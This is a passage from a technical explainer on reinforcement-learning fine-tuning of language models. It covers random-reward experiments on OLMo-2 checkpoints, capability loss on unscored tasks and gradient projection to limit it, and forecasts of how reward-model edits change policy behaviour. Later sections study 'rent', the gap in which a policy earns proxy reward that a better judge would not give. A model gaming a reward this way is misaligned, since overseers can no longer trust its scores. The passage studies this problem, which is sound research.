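| Source of answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

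The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. The coin rewarded the same number of wrong answers for both checkpoints, so the difference came from something about the checkpoints themselves.

The average gains are uncertain, however. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, nine of the 16 runs lost accuracy. Without the one run that reached 80%, the average gain would have been 0.4 points instead of 4.5. Only one of the six statistical tests that Mao and colleagues planned in advance was significant after correction for multiple tests. It showed that the later checkpoint's accuracy changed more, in either direction, when both trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers. So the evidence that the two checkpoints respond differently is stronger than the evidence that the later one benefits more.

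The results also depend on the scoring rule. These checkpoints often answer a question and then invent another one, and the main rule could count a number from the invented question as the answer. Under a second rule that ignores everything after the first answer, the checkpoints' starting order reverses, with the earlier one at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. Mao and colleagues haven't validated this second rule, so it isn't clear which checkpoint was more accurate at the start. By the second rule, training lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of answers, and raised the later checkpoint's to 38.4% or 39.3%. The two still responded differently to identical data, but some of the change may have been in when they stopped writing rather than how well they calculated.

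### Equal accuracy, unequal gains

Mao and colleagues also trained many OLMo-2 checkpoints with correct rewards. Two of them, taken after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining, each solved 3.5% of the test problems before this training. After 500 updates, the four runs from the earlier checkpoint solved 3.5%, 4.5%, 4.5% and 8.5%, while the four from the later checkpoint solved 16.5%, 19.5%, 33.5% and 55%.

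The reward in this comparison was a rule that anyone can read in full, and the two base models had the same size, architecture and accuracy. Reading the rule or checking a benchmark score would not have shown which checkpoint would improve more. Mao and colleagues compared the runs in pairs. With only four pairs, a paired test can't reach the usual level of statistical significance, but the gap in average final accuracy is large, at about 26 points.

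Reward variance may explain the difference. The 3.5% is the accuracy of each checkpoint when it always picks the most probable next token, but training uses varied samples. For a rule that returns 0 or 1, the reward variance on a question is p(1 − p), where p is the share of sampled answers that are correct. If every sampled answer is wrong, the variance is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. The later checkpoint's samples may have included occasional correct answers to many more questions. This remains a guess because, as Mao and colleagues note, they matched only the accuracy of the most probable answers, not the full range of answers.

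### How much one language model's results can vary

Repeated runs from one checkpoint sometimes differed as much as runs from different checkpoints. With correct rewards, four runs from the checkpoint at 1,259 billion tokens finished at 1.5%, 57%, 66.5% and 72.5%. With random rewards, eight runs from the checkpoint 5 billion tokens into mid-training started at 13.5% and finished anywhere from 2.5% to 77.5%.

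That checkpoint gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, while another only 8 billion tokens later lost an average of 11.8. Of the 12 mid-training checkpoints that Mao and colleagues tested, three gained more than 10 points on average. Fifteen of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints finished at 50% or above, compared with none of the 200 from earlier checkpoints. All 15 fell below 50% when answers also had to be in the requested format to count.

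The prompts also affect the results. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and used random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the accuracy of an OLMo-2 checkpoint changed by an average of 12.6 percentage points, mostly downwards, although in one run it rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy changed by an average of only 1.1 points.

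They gave the same maths instruction and random tokens to two other language models, with eight runs each. On average, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.6 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.9. Four of the Qwen runs gained more than 10 points, compared with one of the Llama runs. Eight runs are too few to measure these averages precisely, but Shao and colleagues also found a difference between Qwen and Llama in the same direction.

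### Do random rewards tell us anything about learned reward models?

A learned reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so the effects of its preferences add up over thousands of updates, while the effects of rewards assigned by coin flip tend to cancel. Differences between language models that appear under random rewards might not matter once the reward consistently favors some answers over others.

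But language models also respond differently to consistent rewards. The two OLMo-2 checkpoints with equal accuracy diverged under correct rewards, which are completely consistent, and the gains in the test of public reward models came from learned ones. Rewards that are partly random give further evidence. If a rule gives the wrong verdict on a randomly chosen 40% of questions, the average covariance between reward and correctness falls to 20% of its normal value. The formula then predicts slower learning in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in such rules, report a test of this on Qwen2.5-7B. With 40% of questions reversed, its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the remaining covariance was twice as large. (The contamination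 of MATH-500 may have helped Qwen here too.)

A learned reward can also resemble a coin flip for one ability. Suppose a reward model scores only politeness, and a language model's polite answers are correct exactly as often as its blunt ones. The covariance between reward and correctness is then zero, so the formula predicts no change in accuracy on average. Even with zero covariance, an individual run can end far from its starting accuracy, as the OLMo-2 runs show. The comparison isn't exact, because a politeness reward, unlike coin flips, consistently pushes the model towards one kind of answer.

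GRPO can magnify tiny differences between a learned reward's scores. It divides by the standard deviation within each group, so two answers with scores of 0.501 and 0.499 get the same weight as two with scores of 1 and 0. If the small difference is arbitrary, the update is close to random with respect to correctness. Razin and colleagues similarly warn that multiplying a low-variance reward by a constant can amplify the noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal. In their preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards didn't change the relative performance of the reward models.

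## Can a reward model reveal losses on tasks it never scores?

A reward model trained on everyday conversation may never score a translation or an arithmetic problem, yet training against it can make a language model better or worse at both. The formula for the optimum doesn't capture these effects because they come from changes to the weights that all tasks share, so we have to look at how a training step changes those weights.

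### How training on chat can change arithmetic

Write θ for the policy's weights, J(θ) for its average reward on chat prompts, and L(θ) for its loss on arithmetic, which is low when correct answers are probable. The gradient ∇J lists how fast the average reward rises as each weight increases, and ∇L does the same for the arithmetic loss. A training step of size η changes the weights by Δθ = η∇J. For a small step, the change in the arithmetic loss follows from a first-order expansion, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, also use to design a training method:

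$$L(\theta+\Delta\theta)-L(\theta)\;\approx\;\nabla L\cdot\Delta\theta\;=\;\eta\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla J$$

The inner product ∇L·∇J multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The step that raises the chat reward also raises the arithmetic loss if this sum is positive, and lowers it if the sum is negative.

The reward model affects only part of this product. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the average reward is the average of (r − r̄)∇log π(y|x) over the policy's answers, where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. Substituting this gives

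$$\Delta L\;\approx\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y),\,s(x,y)\big)\big],\qquad s(x,y)=\nabla L\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here s(x, y) is the rate at which making answer y to chat prompt x more probable would raise the arithmetic loss. The formula is again a within-prompt covariance, with s in place of the capability score. The reward model supplies r, but s depends entirely on the policy's weights. A reward model's own gradients are with respect to its own weights and don't appear in the formula.

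The consequences appear even in a language model with only two weights, θ, which both start at zero. The model gives a friendly answer to a chat prompt with probability σ(a·θ), where a = (1, 0), and a correct answer to an arithmetic question with probability σ(b·θ). The reward is 1 for a friendly answer and 0 for a blunt one. The initial gradient of the average reward is 0.25a, so a step with η = 4 moves the weights to (1, 0). The table shows the result for three language models that differ only in b.

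| Language model | b | Friendly answers | Correct arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 50% → 73.1% | 50% → 64.6% |
| B | (0, 1) | 50% → 73.1% | 50% → 50% |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | 50% → 73.1% | 50% → 35.4% |

The three models behave identically on chat and arithmetic before training. After training, they still behave identically on chat, but their arithmetic differs. Someone with the reward model and unlimited samples from all three base models could not have predicted this difference, because predicting it requires b, and therefore access to the base model's weights.

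If we know which language model the reward model was built from, we could compute the gradients in that language model and use them to approximate the policy's gradients. This might work when the language model and the policy are closely related, but the prediction would no longer be based on the reward model alone.

### The regressions in InstructGPT

Such losses have been a concern since OpenAI first trained models to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on human rankings, and then ran PPO. People much preferred the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3. But with ordinary PPO, performance fell on public tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and French-to-English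 translation.

The reward model was trained on little that resembled these tests. More than 96% of the data was in English. Almost half of its training prompts asked for free writing, and only 2.6% asked a question to be answered from a given text.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

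The new term rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ sets its weight. Its gradient pushes the policy to predict that text better, which can offset a harmful component of the reward's gradient. Adding the term greatly reduced the regressions and hardly affected how much people liked the answers. The reward model stayed the same, so it can't have determined the size of the capability loss by itself.

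The comparison was with the original GPT-3, not with the model just before PPO, so the regressions may include damage from the supervised stage. In that stage, the models trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs and began to overfit after the first, as measured by validation loss. More recent experiments suggest that this stage is as plausible a cause of the regressions as the reward.

In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this kind of training made small language models perform worse and large ones perform better. This also suggests that the loss depends on the language model. Both results come from language models and training recipes that developers have long since replaced.

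### Reinforcement learning now seems to forget less than imitation

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce supplied answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on answers it generates itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and a programming test.

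Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left scores on the other benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar results on the new task only with large losses on the other benchmarks, especially after training on mathematics.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in other models and tasks. They trained models on IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU or Countdown (a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target). For supervised fine-tuning, a larger Llama model wrote the answers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, on the training task and on average across the other tasks.

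| Language model | Training task | Supervised: this task | Supervised: others | GRPO: this task | GRPO: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
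| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

The difference came from training on answers generated by the current policy. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of it. The KL penalty doesn't explain the difference, because GRPO did about as well without it as with β = 0.05, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

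In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also holds for models without instruction tuning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained the checkpoints on mathematics problems, using either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or GRPO with a rule that checked the final answer. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, whether it used one solution per problem or about 23, while GRPO left the average essentially unchanged.

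When Bansal and colleagues averaged a supervised update with a reinforcement learning update at every step, the model also kept its scores on the general benchmarks. So training on worked solutions doesn't always cause forgetting, even though they come from outside the model.

They also found that pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, predicts part of the outcome before training. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k on mathematics tests before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k on the same tests afterward. Pass@k is a property of the base model, and it predicted performance in mathematics, not losses on the general benchmarks, which were so small under GRPO that there was little to predict.

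### Does distance from the base model predict the loss?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This reverses the direction of the training penalty, so it averages over the base model's answers instead of the policy's. It needs no data from the old tasks, so it is practical when nobody can list everything a language model can do.

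Most of the evidence comes from an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. Further training used only the digits, and accepted any even digit as the answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. The table shows how much of the variance in forgetting about clothing each measurement explained when fitted with a quadratic curve.

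| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from base model to trained model | 0.96 |
| KL from trained model to base model | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its starting point, and used them for supervised training. The classifier forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that, in the classifier, forgetting depends more on the distance from the starting point than on the training algorithm.

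For the language models, the R² fell to 0.71. That fit combines supervised runs, which moved far from the original model and forgot a lot, with reinforcement learning runs, which did neither. Much of the fit may therefore reflect the difference between the two groups, and it doesn't show that KL divergence can distinguish a harmful reinforcement learning run from a harmless one.

A check by Chen and colleagues gives more reason for doubt. In 18 runs with two small language models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). Pooling three tasks probably weakened the correlation, because divergences on Countdown were often more than ten times as large as on the other two. But in the six GRPO runs, divergence ranged from 0.4 to 70.6, while changes on tasks other than the one trained on ranged only from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.6, and the only gain came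 in the run with the largest divergence.

The two-weight example shows why KL divergence can't fully explain the effect on other tasks. Models A, B and C all moved the same distance on chat, about 0.12 nats, but one improved at arithmetic, one stayed the same and one got worse. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved on the new task, but the effect on another task also depends on the direction of the move in weight space.

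There is a plausible reason why distance could nonetheless predict forgetting so well in the classifier. It had just trained on clothing, so its clothing loss was probably close to a minimum, where the gradient ∇L is nearly zero. The first-order term then almost vanishes, and the next term in the expansion takes over:

$$\Delta L\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum, the term containing H is never negative, so moving the weights in any direction cannot lower the loss, and larger movements usually raise it more. Once the weights have moved away from the minimum, ∇L is no longer zero, and further steps in the same direction have a positive inner product with it. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the cosine between each training update and the gradient of the clothing loss. They found that updates with larger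 changes in KL divergence tended to point more towards higher clothing loss, but they say the mechanism is still unknown. A large language model is unlikely to be at a minimum for every benchmark, so its performance on some can improve.

Even if KL divergence predicted forgetting perfectly, the reward model alone would not be enough for a forecast, because the divergence depends on the reward variance among the base model's answers. Someone with those answers could estimate how far training will move the policy, but would still need the inner product to know how that will affect arithmetic.

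### Why these results may understate the cost of a learned reward

The recent experiments on reinforcement learning all used rules that check answers. A learned reward model may push a policy much further.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that training with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty converges to the policy closest to the base model among those that always succeed. If the network could represent any policy, this would be the base model restricted to its correct answers. When a fraction p of the base model's answers to a prompt are correct, this restricted policy's KL divergence from the base model, in the direction of the usual penalty, is −ln p, or 1.4 nats for p = 25%. Once every answer is correct, all answers earn the same reward, so the reward provides no incentive for further change.

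A learned reward model rarely gives many answers exactly the same score, so without a penalty the best policy gives only the top-scoring one. If the base model gives that answer one time in a million, the policy's divergence from the base model is 13.8 nats. A real training run might never get that far, but training on the reward keeps pushing the policy in that direction.

Chen and colleagues found a related limit in a simulation. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves, and trained a mixture of two other bell curves to match them. The training method that stood in for reinforcement learning preserved the old curve when the new one was nearby. As they moved the new curve further away, the mixture began to lose the old curve under this method too.

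Newer models have also shown real losses during training with learned rewards. For example, Qwen3-8B's mathematics score fell in the experiment by Lai and colleagues. The finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting is therefore well supported for rules that check answers, but it doesn't show that training against reward models in general is safe for other abilities.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

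If interference comes from the inner product of two gradients, it should be possible to reduce it by changing the update. Sun and colleagues do this for safety training. They compute the gradients of the loss on small sets of general examples, and build a set of perpendicular unit vectors U that spans them. Then they subtract the part of the safety gradient g that lies in this space:

$$\tilde g = g - U\,(U^{\top}g)$$

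The remaining update is at right angles to every reference gradient, so to first order it leaves the reference losses unchanged. It provably lowers the safety loss faster than any other direction with this property.

In the two-weight example, the chat update is (1, 0) and the arithmetic direction for model C is (−0.6, 0.8). The projected update is (0.64, 0.48), which leaves arithmetic at 50% and raises the share of friendly answers to 65.5%, instead of the 73.1% from the ordinary update. The projection also removes helpful interference. For model A, it keeps arithmetic at 50%, although the ordinary update would have raised it to 64.6%.

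Sun and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. They report that projection raised the average gain from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are hard to interpret because they average the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, four of which measure safety and six other qualities. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Qwen scored 3.33% before training, 0.53% after ordinary training and 3.03% after training with projection. The 2.5-point difference between the two trained versions accounts for about 86% of the reported improvement for Qwen. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than all of the reported improvement.

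Simple averages of the published scores give a clearer picture:

| Language model | Training | Safety, 4 tests | General, 6 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With projection | 80.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With projection | 87.8 | 55.0 |

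Projection reduced the loss on general tasks from 6.3 points to 1.4 for Llama and from 5.1 to 1.9 for Qwen, with almost the same safety scores. Mixing in general data, which resembles the remedy for InstructGPT, did less well, keeping Qwen's general average at 54.1 but lowering its safety average to 73.7.

A different update rule removed most of the loss without any change to the safety data. This suggests that a substantial part of the loss came from changing the policy's weights in directions that weren't needed to learn from those data. Sun and colleagues don't claim that interference explains every loss, and they tested only supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Both methods trained on a fixed set of answers, which the other studies suggest may cause more forgetting than training on the policy's own answers.

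One additional test used reference gradients from only one kind of data. With DPO on Qwen, gradients from examples about truthfulness kept the SimpleQA score at 3.17%, compared with 1.94% for gradients from examples about helpfulness. Protecting an ability therefore depends on choosing suitable reference data, and so would a forecast based on these gradients.

The second test used reference gradients that were computed once and never updated. SimpleQA finished at 1.50%, about the same as the 1.57% without projection and below the 3.35% reached when the gradients were recomputed every five steps. MMLU was higher without updates, at 74.9% compared with 72.8% with frequent updates. The gradients evidently changed a lot during training. A forecaster who computed the inner product from the base model's weights would have an accurate value for the first steps, but it might soon be out of date.

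### What inspection could reveal

Some losses on unscored tasks come from habits that the reward model reinforces. An inspector can look for these habits by scoring pairs of answers that differ in one respect. For example, a reward model might score refusals above harmless answers to chemistry questions. It might also score a bare number above a worked solution, which could make a policy worse at problems it can solve only step by step.

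Format can lower a benchmark score without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a reading test asks when a tower was built and the reference answer is "1889". A model that has learned to chat might reply "It was built in 1889". Only one of its five words matches the reference, so precision is 0.2 and recall is 1. The usual overlap score is then 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or 0.33, instead of 1. An inspector could detect the pressure toward chattier replies by scoring both answers with the reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues recognised that such format mismatches can look like forgetting on a benchmark, so they also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same structure as in the base model, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56, so at least in the supervised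 runs, more than the format had changed.

If a reward model's scores favor a habit such as brevity, that is a reason to test for a particular loss, but it doesn't establish that the loss will occur. Even if training reinforces the habit on chat prompts, the habit must also spread to reading tests or arithmetic to cause a loss there, and whether it does again depends on the policy's weights. For example, a language model may learn to be brief in conversation but still show its working in mathematics.

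None of these studies tried to predict benchmark losses from the properties of a reward model. Ouyang et al. used a learned reward model but measured the losses after training. Shenfeld et al., Chen et al. and Bansal et al. used rule-based rewards in their reinforcement learning experiments, and Sun et al. trained without a separate reward model. A direct test would train one base model against many learned reward models, with the same prompts and settings, and compare the losses on unrelated benchmarks with predictions made from the reward models before training.

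Such a test could show how often visible habits cause the losses, but a clean inspection still wouldn't guarantee that training will cause none. The reward in the two-weight example neither favors nor penalizes refusals, length or format, and anyone can read it in full, yet training on it lowered model C's arithmetic accuracy by 14.6 points.

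## How much better are forecasts that use the base model?

Samples from the base model show which answers it already gives, although a forecaster could not have used them to distinguish models A, B and C in the two-weight example. Once a reward model has scored the sampled answers, a forecaster can calculate the covariance between reward and any measurable feature of the text. Wang and colleagues tested how well this covariance predicts the effect of editing a reward model, for example by retraining it on more data.

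### Two ways to forecast the effect of an edit

Suppose a team replaces its reward model partway through training. The policy at that moment plays the part of the base model, and the forecast takes three steps:

1. Sample about 16 answers from the policy to each of a few hundred prompts.
2. Score every answer with both reward models, and subtract the old score from the new one to get Δr.
3. For each feature f, such as the number of headers, calculate the within-prompt covariance of f with Δr and average it over the prompts.

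The predicted change in the average of f is

$$\Delta \bar f\;\approx\;\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f,\Delta r)\big]$$

This is the covariance formula from the theory, with the change in reward in place of the reward. As before, the factor κ is 1/β at the optimum and roughly the learning rate times the number of steps early in training. In theory κ is the same for every feature, so a forecaster who doesn't know its value can still predict directions and relative sizes.

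The alternative starts from deletion prices, the average falls in score when a feature is removed. If Δp_j is the change in the price of one unit of feature j, the forecast for feature k is

$$\Delta \bar f_k\;\approx\;\kappa\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(f_k,f_j)\,\Delta p_j$$

The two forecasts agree if the edit adds a fixed amount to the score for each header, each list marker and so on, and changes nothing else. Four answers to one prompt show how they can differ:

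| Headers | Tokens | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 500 | +0.6 |
| 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 0 | 500 | 0 |

Suppose that deleting the headers also removes the change in score. The average change for four headers is 0.4, so each header now adds 0.1 more to the score. Both methods then predict the same increase in headers, 0.4κ. Length is unrelated to headers in these answers, so the method that uses the change in score per header predicts no change in length. But the covariance of length with the change in score is 10, so the covariance method predicts longer answers.

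### Implanted preferences and a placebo

To test the forecasts, Wang and colleagues needed reward models that differed in known ways. They chose four features: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of external resources. For each feature, they collected about 600 pairs of an answer with the feature and a copy without it.

They then trained new reward models on these pairs and on the original preference data, using probabilities as labels. If the original reward model scored an answer 0.5 points above its copy, the unchanged label was σ(0.5), or 62%. They added 4 points to the gap to make the feature more valuable, which raised the label to 98.9%, and subtracted points to make it less valuable. They also trained a placebo reward model on the unchanged labels, so it learned to imitate the original. Every reward model trained on the same 5,997 pairs in the same order,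 and only the labels differed.

Eight treated reward models combined higher and lower values of the four features in a balanced design. Six policies that had already trained for 600 steps against the original reward model trained for 50 more against the placebo. Each policy was then split into nine copies, one to train against the placebo and one to train against each treated reward model. All 54 copies trained for 200 steps. The forecasts and their analysis plan were fixed before these runs began.

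Under two of the eight treated reward models, answers grew so long that many reached the length limit, 48% in one case and 30% in the other. The plan excluded such cases from the main analysis, which therefore covers the other six.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Six reward models and four features make 24 changes to predict. In 20 of them, the covariance forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies, and all 20 directions were correct at the end of training. The price forecast also got 20 out of 20. The methods differed more in how well they predicted the sizes of the changes:

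| Feature | Explained by covariance | Explained by prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

On this measure, a forecast of no change would score 0% and a perfect forecast 100%. Both methods used one value of κ per feature, fitted after the runs, so they forecast the relative sizes of the changes but not their overall scale.

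The 50% score comes from a forecast that uses both the reward model and the policy. The price method multiplies price changes by the covariances between features in the policy's own answers, so it needs samples from the policy. Wang and colleagues didn't test a forecast that leaves the policy out.

Their published averages allow a rough version of that test. Suppose each feature changes in proportion to the change in how much the reward model rewards it, measured on answers from before reinforcement learning, with one fitted coefficient per feature. This rule explains about 80% of the average changes in headers and 55% of those in list markers, compared with 76% and 95% for the covariance forecast. It also gets the direction right in all 12 cases for these two features. The rule uses nothing about how the six policies wrote when the edit was made, but it isn't quite a forecast from the reward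 model alone, because the answers came from supervised models rather than from an unrelated source. Scoring analysis may therefore be enough to predict the direction of change when someone has deliberately altered how much a feature is rewarded.

Length had no deletion price, and nobody had edited it on purpose. The table gives its average change in standard deviations:

| Headers | Lists | Summaries | Observed | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
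|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Lower | +1.28 | +0.62 | −0.47 |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | +1.54 | +1.17 | −0.19 |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | +1.18 | +1.54 | +0.22 |
| Higher | Lower | Higher | +0.54 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| Higher | Higher | Lower | +2.01 | +1.67 | +0.46 |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | +0.81 | +1.03 | +0.40 |

(The first three columns show whether the reward model gave the feature a higher or lower value.)

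Answers became longer in every case, even when the reward model had learned to value headers, lists and summaries less. The covariance forecast had the right sign each time, while the price forecast had the wrong sign in two cases. However, a forecast of the same increase in every case would explain 87% of these averages, compared with 92% for the covariance forecast. The covariance method mainly succeeded in predicting the direction of the change in length, and the evidence that it can rank the increases is weaker.

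The covariance forecast's lead over the price forecast also depends on the set-up. The treated reward models differed in how widely their scores varied, and under RLOO a wider spread acts like a higher learning rate. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal spreads from three starting policies, the covariance forecast explained 66% and the price forecast 59%. With GRPO, which rescales rewards automatically, the figures were 75% and 55%.

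### Replacing the reward model with a better one

Implanted preferences are artificial, so Wang and colleagues also tested real replacements, using three reward models from their earlier paper, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). Two were Qwen models, one trained on 20,000 preference pairs and the other on 80,000. The third was a Llama model trained on 20,000 pairs.

This time they kept the κ values from the first experiment, so they forecast the sizes of the changes, as well as the directions, without using the new results. From three starting policies, the covariance method predicted all seven stable directions and explained 66% of the change. With κ fitted to the new runs instead, the covariance method explained 77% and the price method 30%. Adding the other three starting policies later raised the share the covariance method explained with the old κ to 74%. The largest miss was under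 the Llama reward model, where policies added more than three times as many headers as predicted.

This is the best evidence that samples from the policy improve a forecast for ordinary reward models. Replacing a reward model changes thousands of preferences at once, and no list of their strengths will cover them all.

### When the ranking reversed

The same formula can forecast quality if a quality score replaces f. Wang and colleagues forecast changes in gold reward and in the gap between proxy and gold reward, which they call rent. A growing gap means the policy is earning reward that a better judge would not give.

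The forecast ranked the six implanted edits almost perfectly at first and almost in reverse later. The table gives Spearman correlations between the forecast and observed changes in the gap:

| Experiment | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, six starting policies | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| RLOO, equal spreads, three starting policies | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| GRPO, three starting policies | 0.89 | −0.83 |

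The early changes were tiny, ranging in the first experiment from a fall of 0.029 standard deviations to a rise of 0.024. By the end, the gap had grown under all six edits, by up to 0.232. The forecast therefore ranked the small early effects correctly but missed the larger ones that followed.

Running each edit for 30 training steps and keeping the best one would have failed in the same way. The observed ranking at about step 25 had a correlation of −0.77 with the observed ranking at the end.

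The gap shrank and gold reward rose under each of the three real replacements, as forecast, and their order at step 200 was the same as at the start. But three items have only six possible orders, so a random guess would get the order right one time in six, and the match is limited evidence.

The ranking may have reversed because of how far the policies moved from their starting points. They moved furthest after edits that made headers less valuable, and the gap grew most where they had moved furthest. Under those edits, the number of headers fell two to three times as much as forecast. None of the real replacements made headers less valuable, which fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so they ran a new test in which formatting became more valuable in some runs and less valuable in others. The policies again moved further when formatting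 became less valuable, but larger movements did not correspond to larger drops in gold reward.

The new runs showed that the incentive can change during training. After 400 steps, the researchers sampled fresh answers and recalculated the covariance for policies trained with a reduced reward for formatting. With β = 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting was twice as strong as at the start. With β = 0.005, it had changed sign, so the same reward model now encouraged formatting, relative to the placebo. The researchers don't know why. They recommend repeating the forecast at a checkpoint and watching the KL divergence, because a forecast from samples taken at the start of training may not describe the incentives once the policy has changed.

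A shrinking gap also doesn't guarantee better answers. Wang and colleagues applied the formula to 13 changes to the training reward that they had already tried, including length penalties and random audits by a stronger judge. The formula's ranking of the changes by their effect on the gap correlated with the observed ranking at 0.91 to 0.99, but for gold reward the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.51. A change can narrow the gap by lowering proxy reward without improving quality. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a length penalty and an ensemble of reward models from different families each led to lower judged quality than training with no audit.

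### Limits of the covariance forecast

A forecaster who relied on 1/β for κ would overestimate most changes. With β = 0.005, the theoretical value is 200, but the fitted values after 200 steps were between 41 and 49. The difference remained in longer runs. At the optimum, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0025 should multiply the response by four, but in runs of 400 steps the response only about doubled, from 3.9 extra formatting elements per answer to 7.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that training contains a hidden pull towards the starting policy, equivalent to adding about 0.0065 to β. In a later test, the estimated addition was 0.0029 when formatting became more valuable and zero when it became less valuable. A team therefore has to estimate κ from an earlier edit in the same training set-up.

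All the policies had 1.7 billion parameters and came from one pretrained model. The features covered only formatting, summaries, resource lists and length. Nobody tested the trained policies on arithmetic, programming or reading comprehension. The same three steps would work with correctness as the feature if someone checked each sampled answer, but they would predict changes only on the kinds of prompts used in training.

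### Combining policies that already exist

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts a whole policy instead of a list of features, and builds it from policies already trained on other rewards.

The method follows from the formula for the optimum. Suppose several policies, called experts, started from the same base model π₀ and trained on rewards r₁, r₂ and so on. If a new reward is a weighted sum of those rewards, with weights α_k, the optimal policy for it is

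$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

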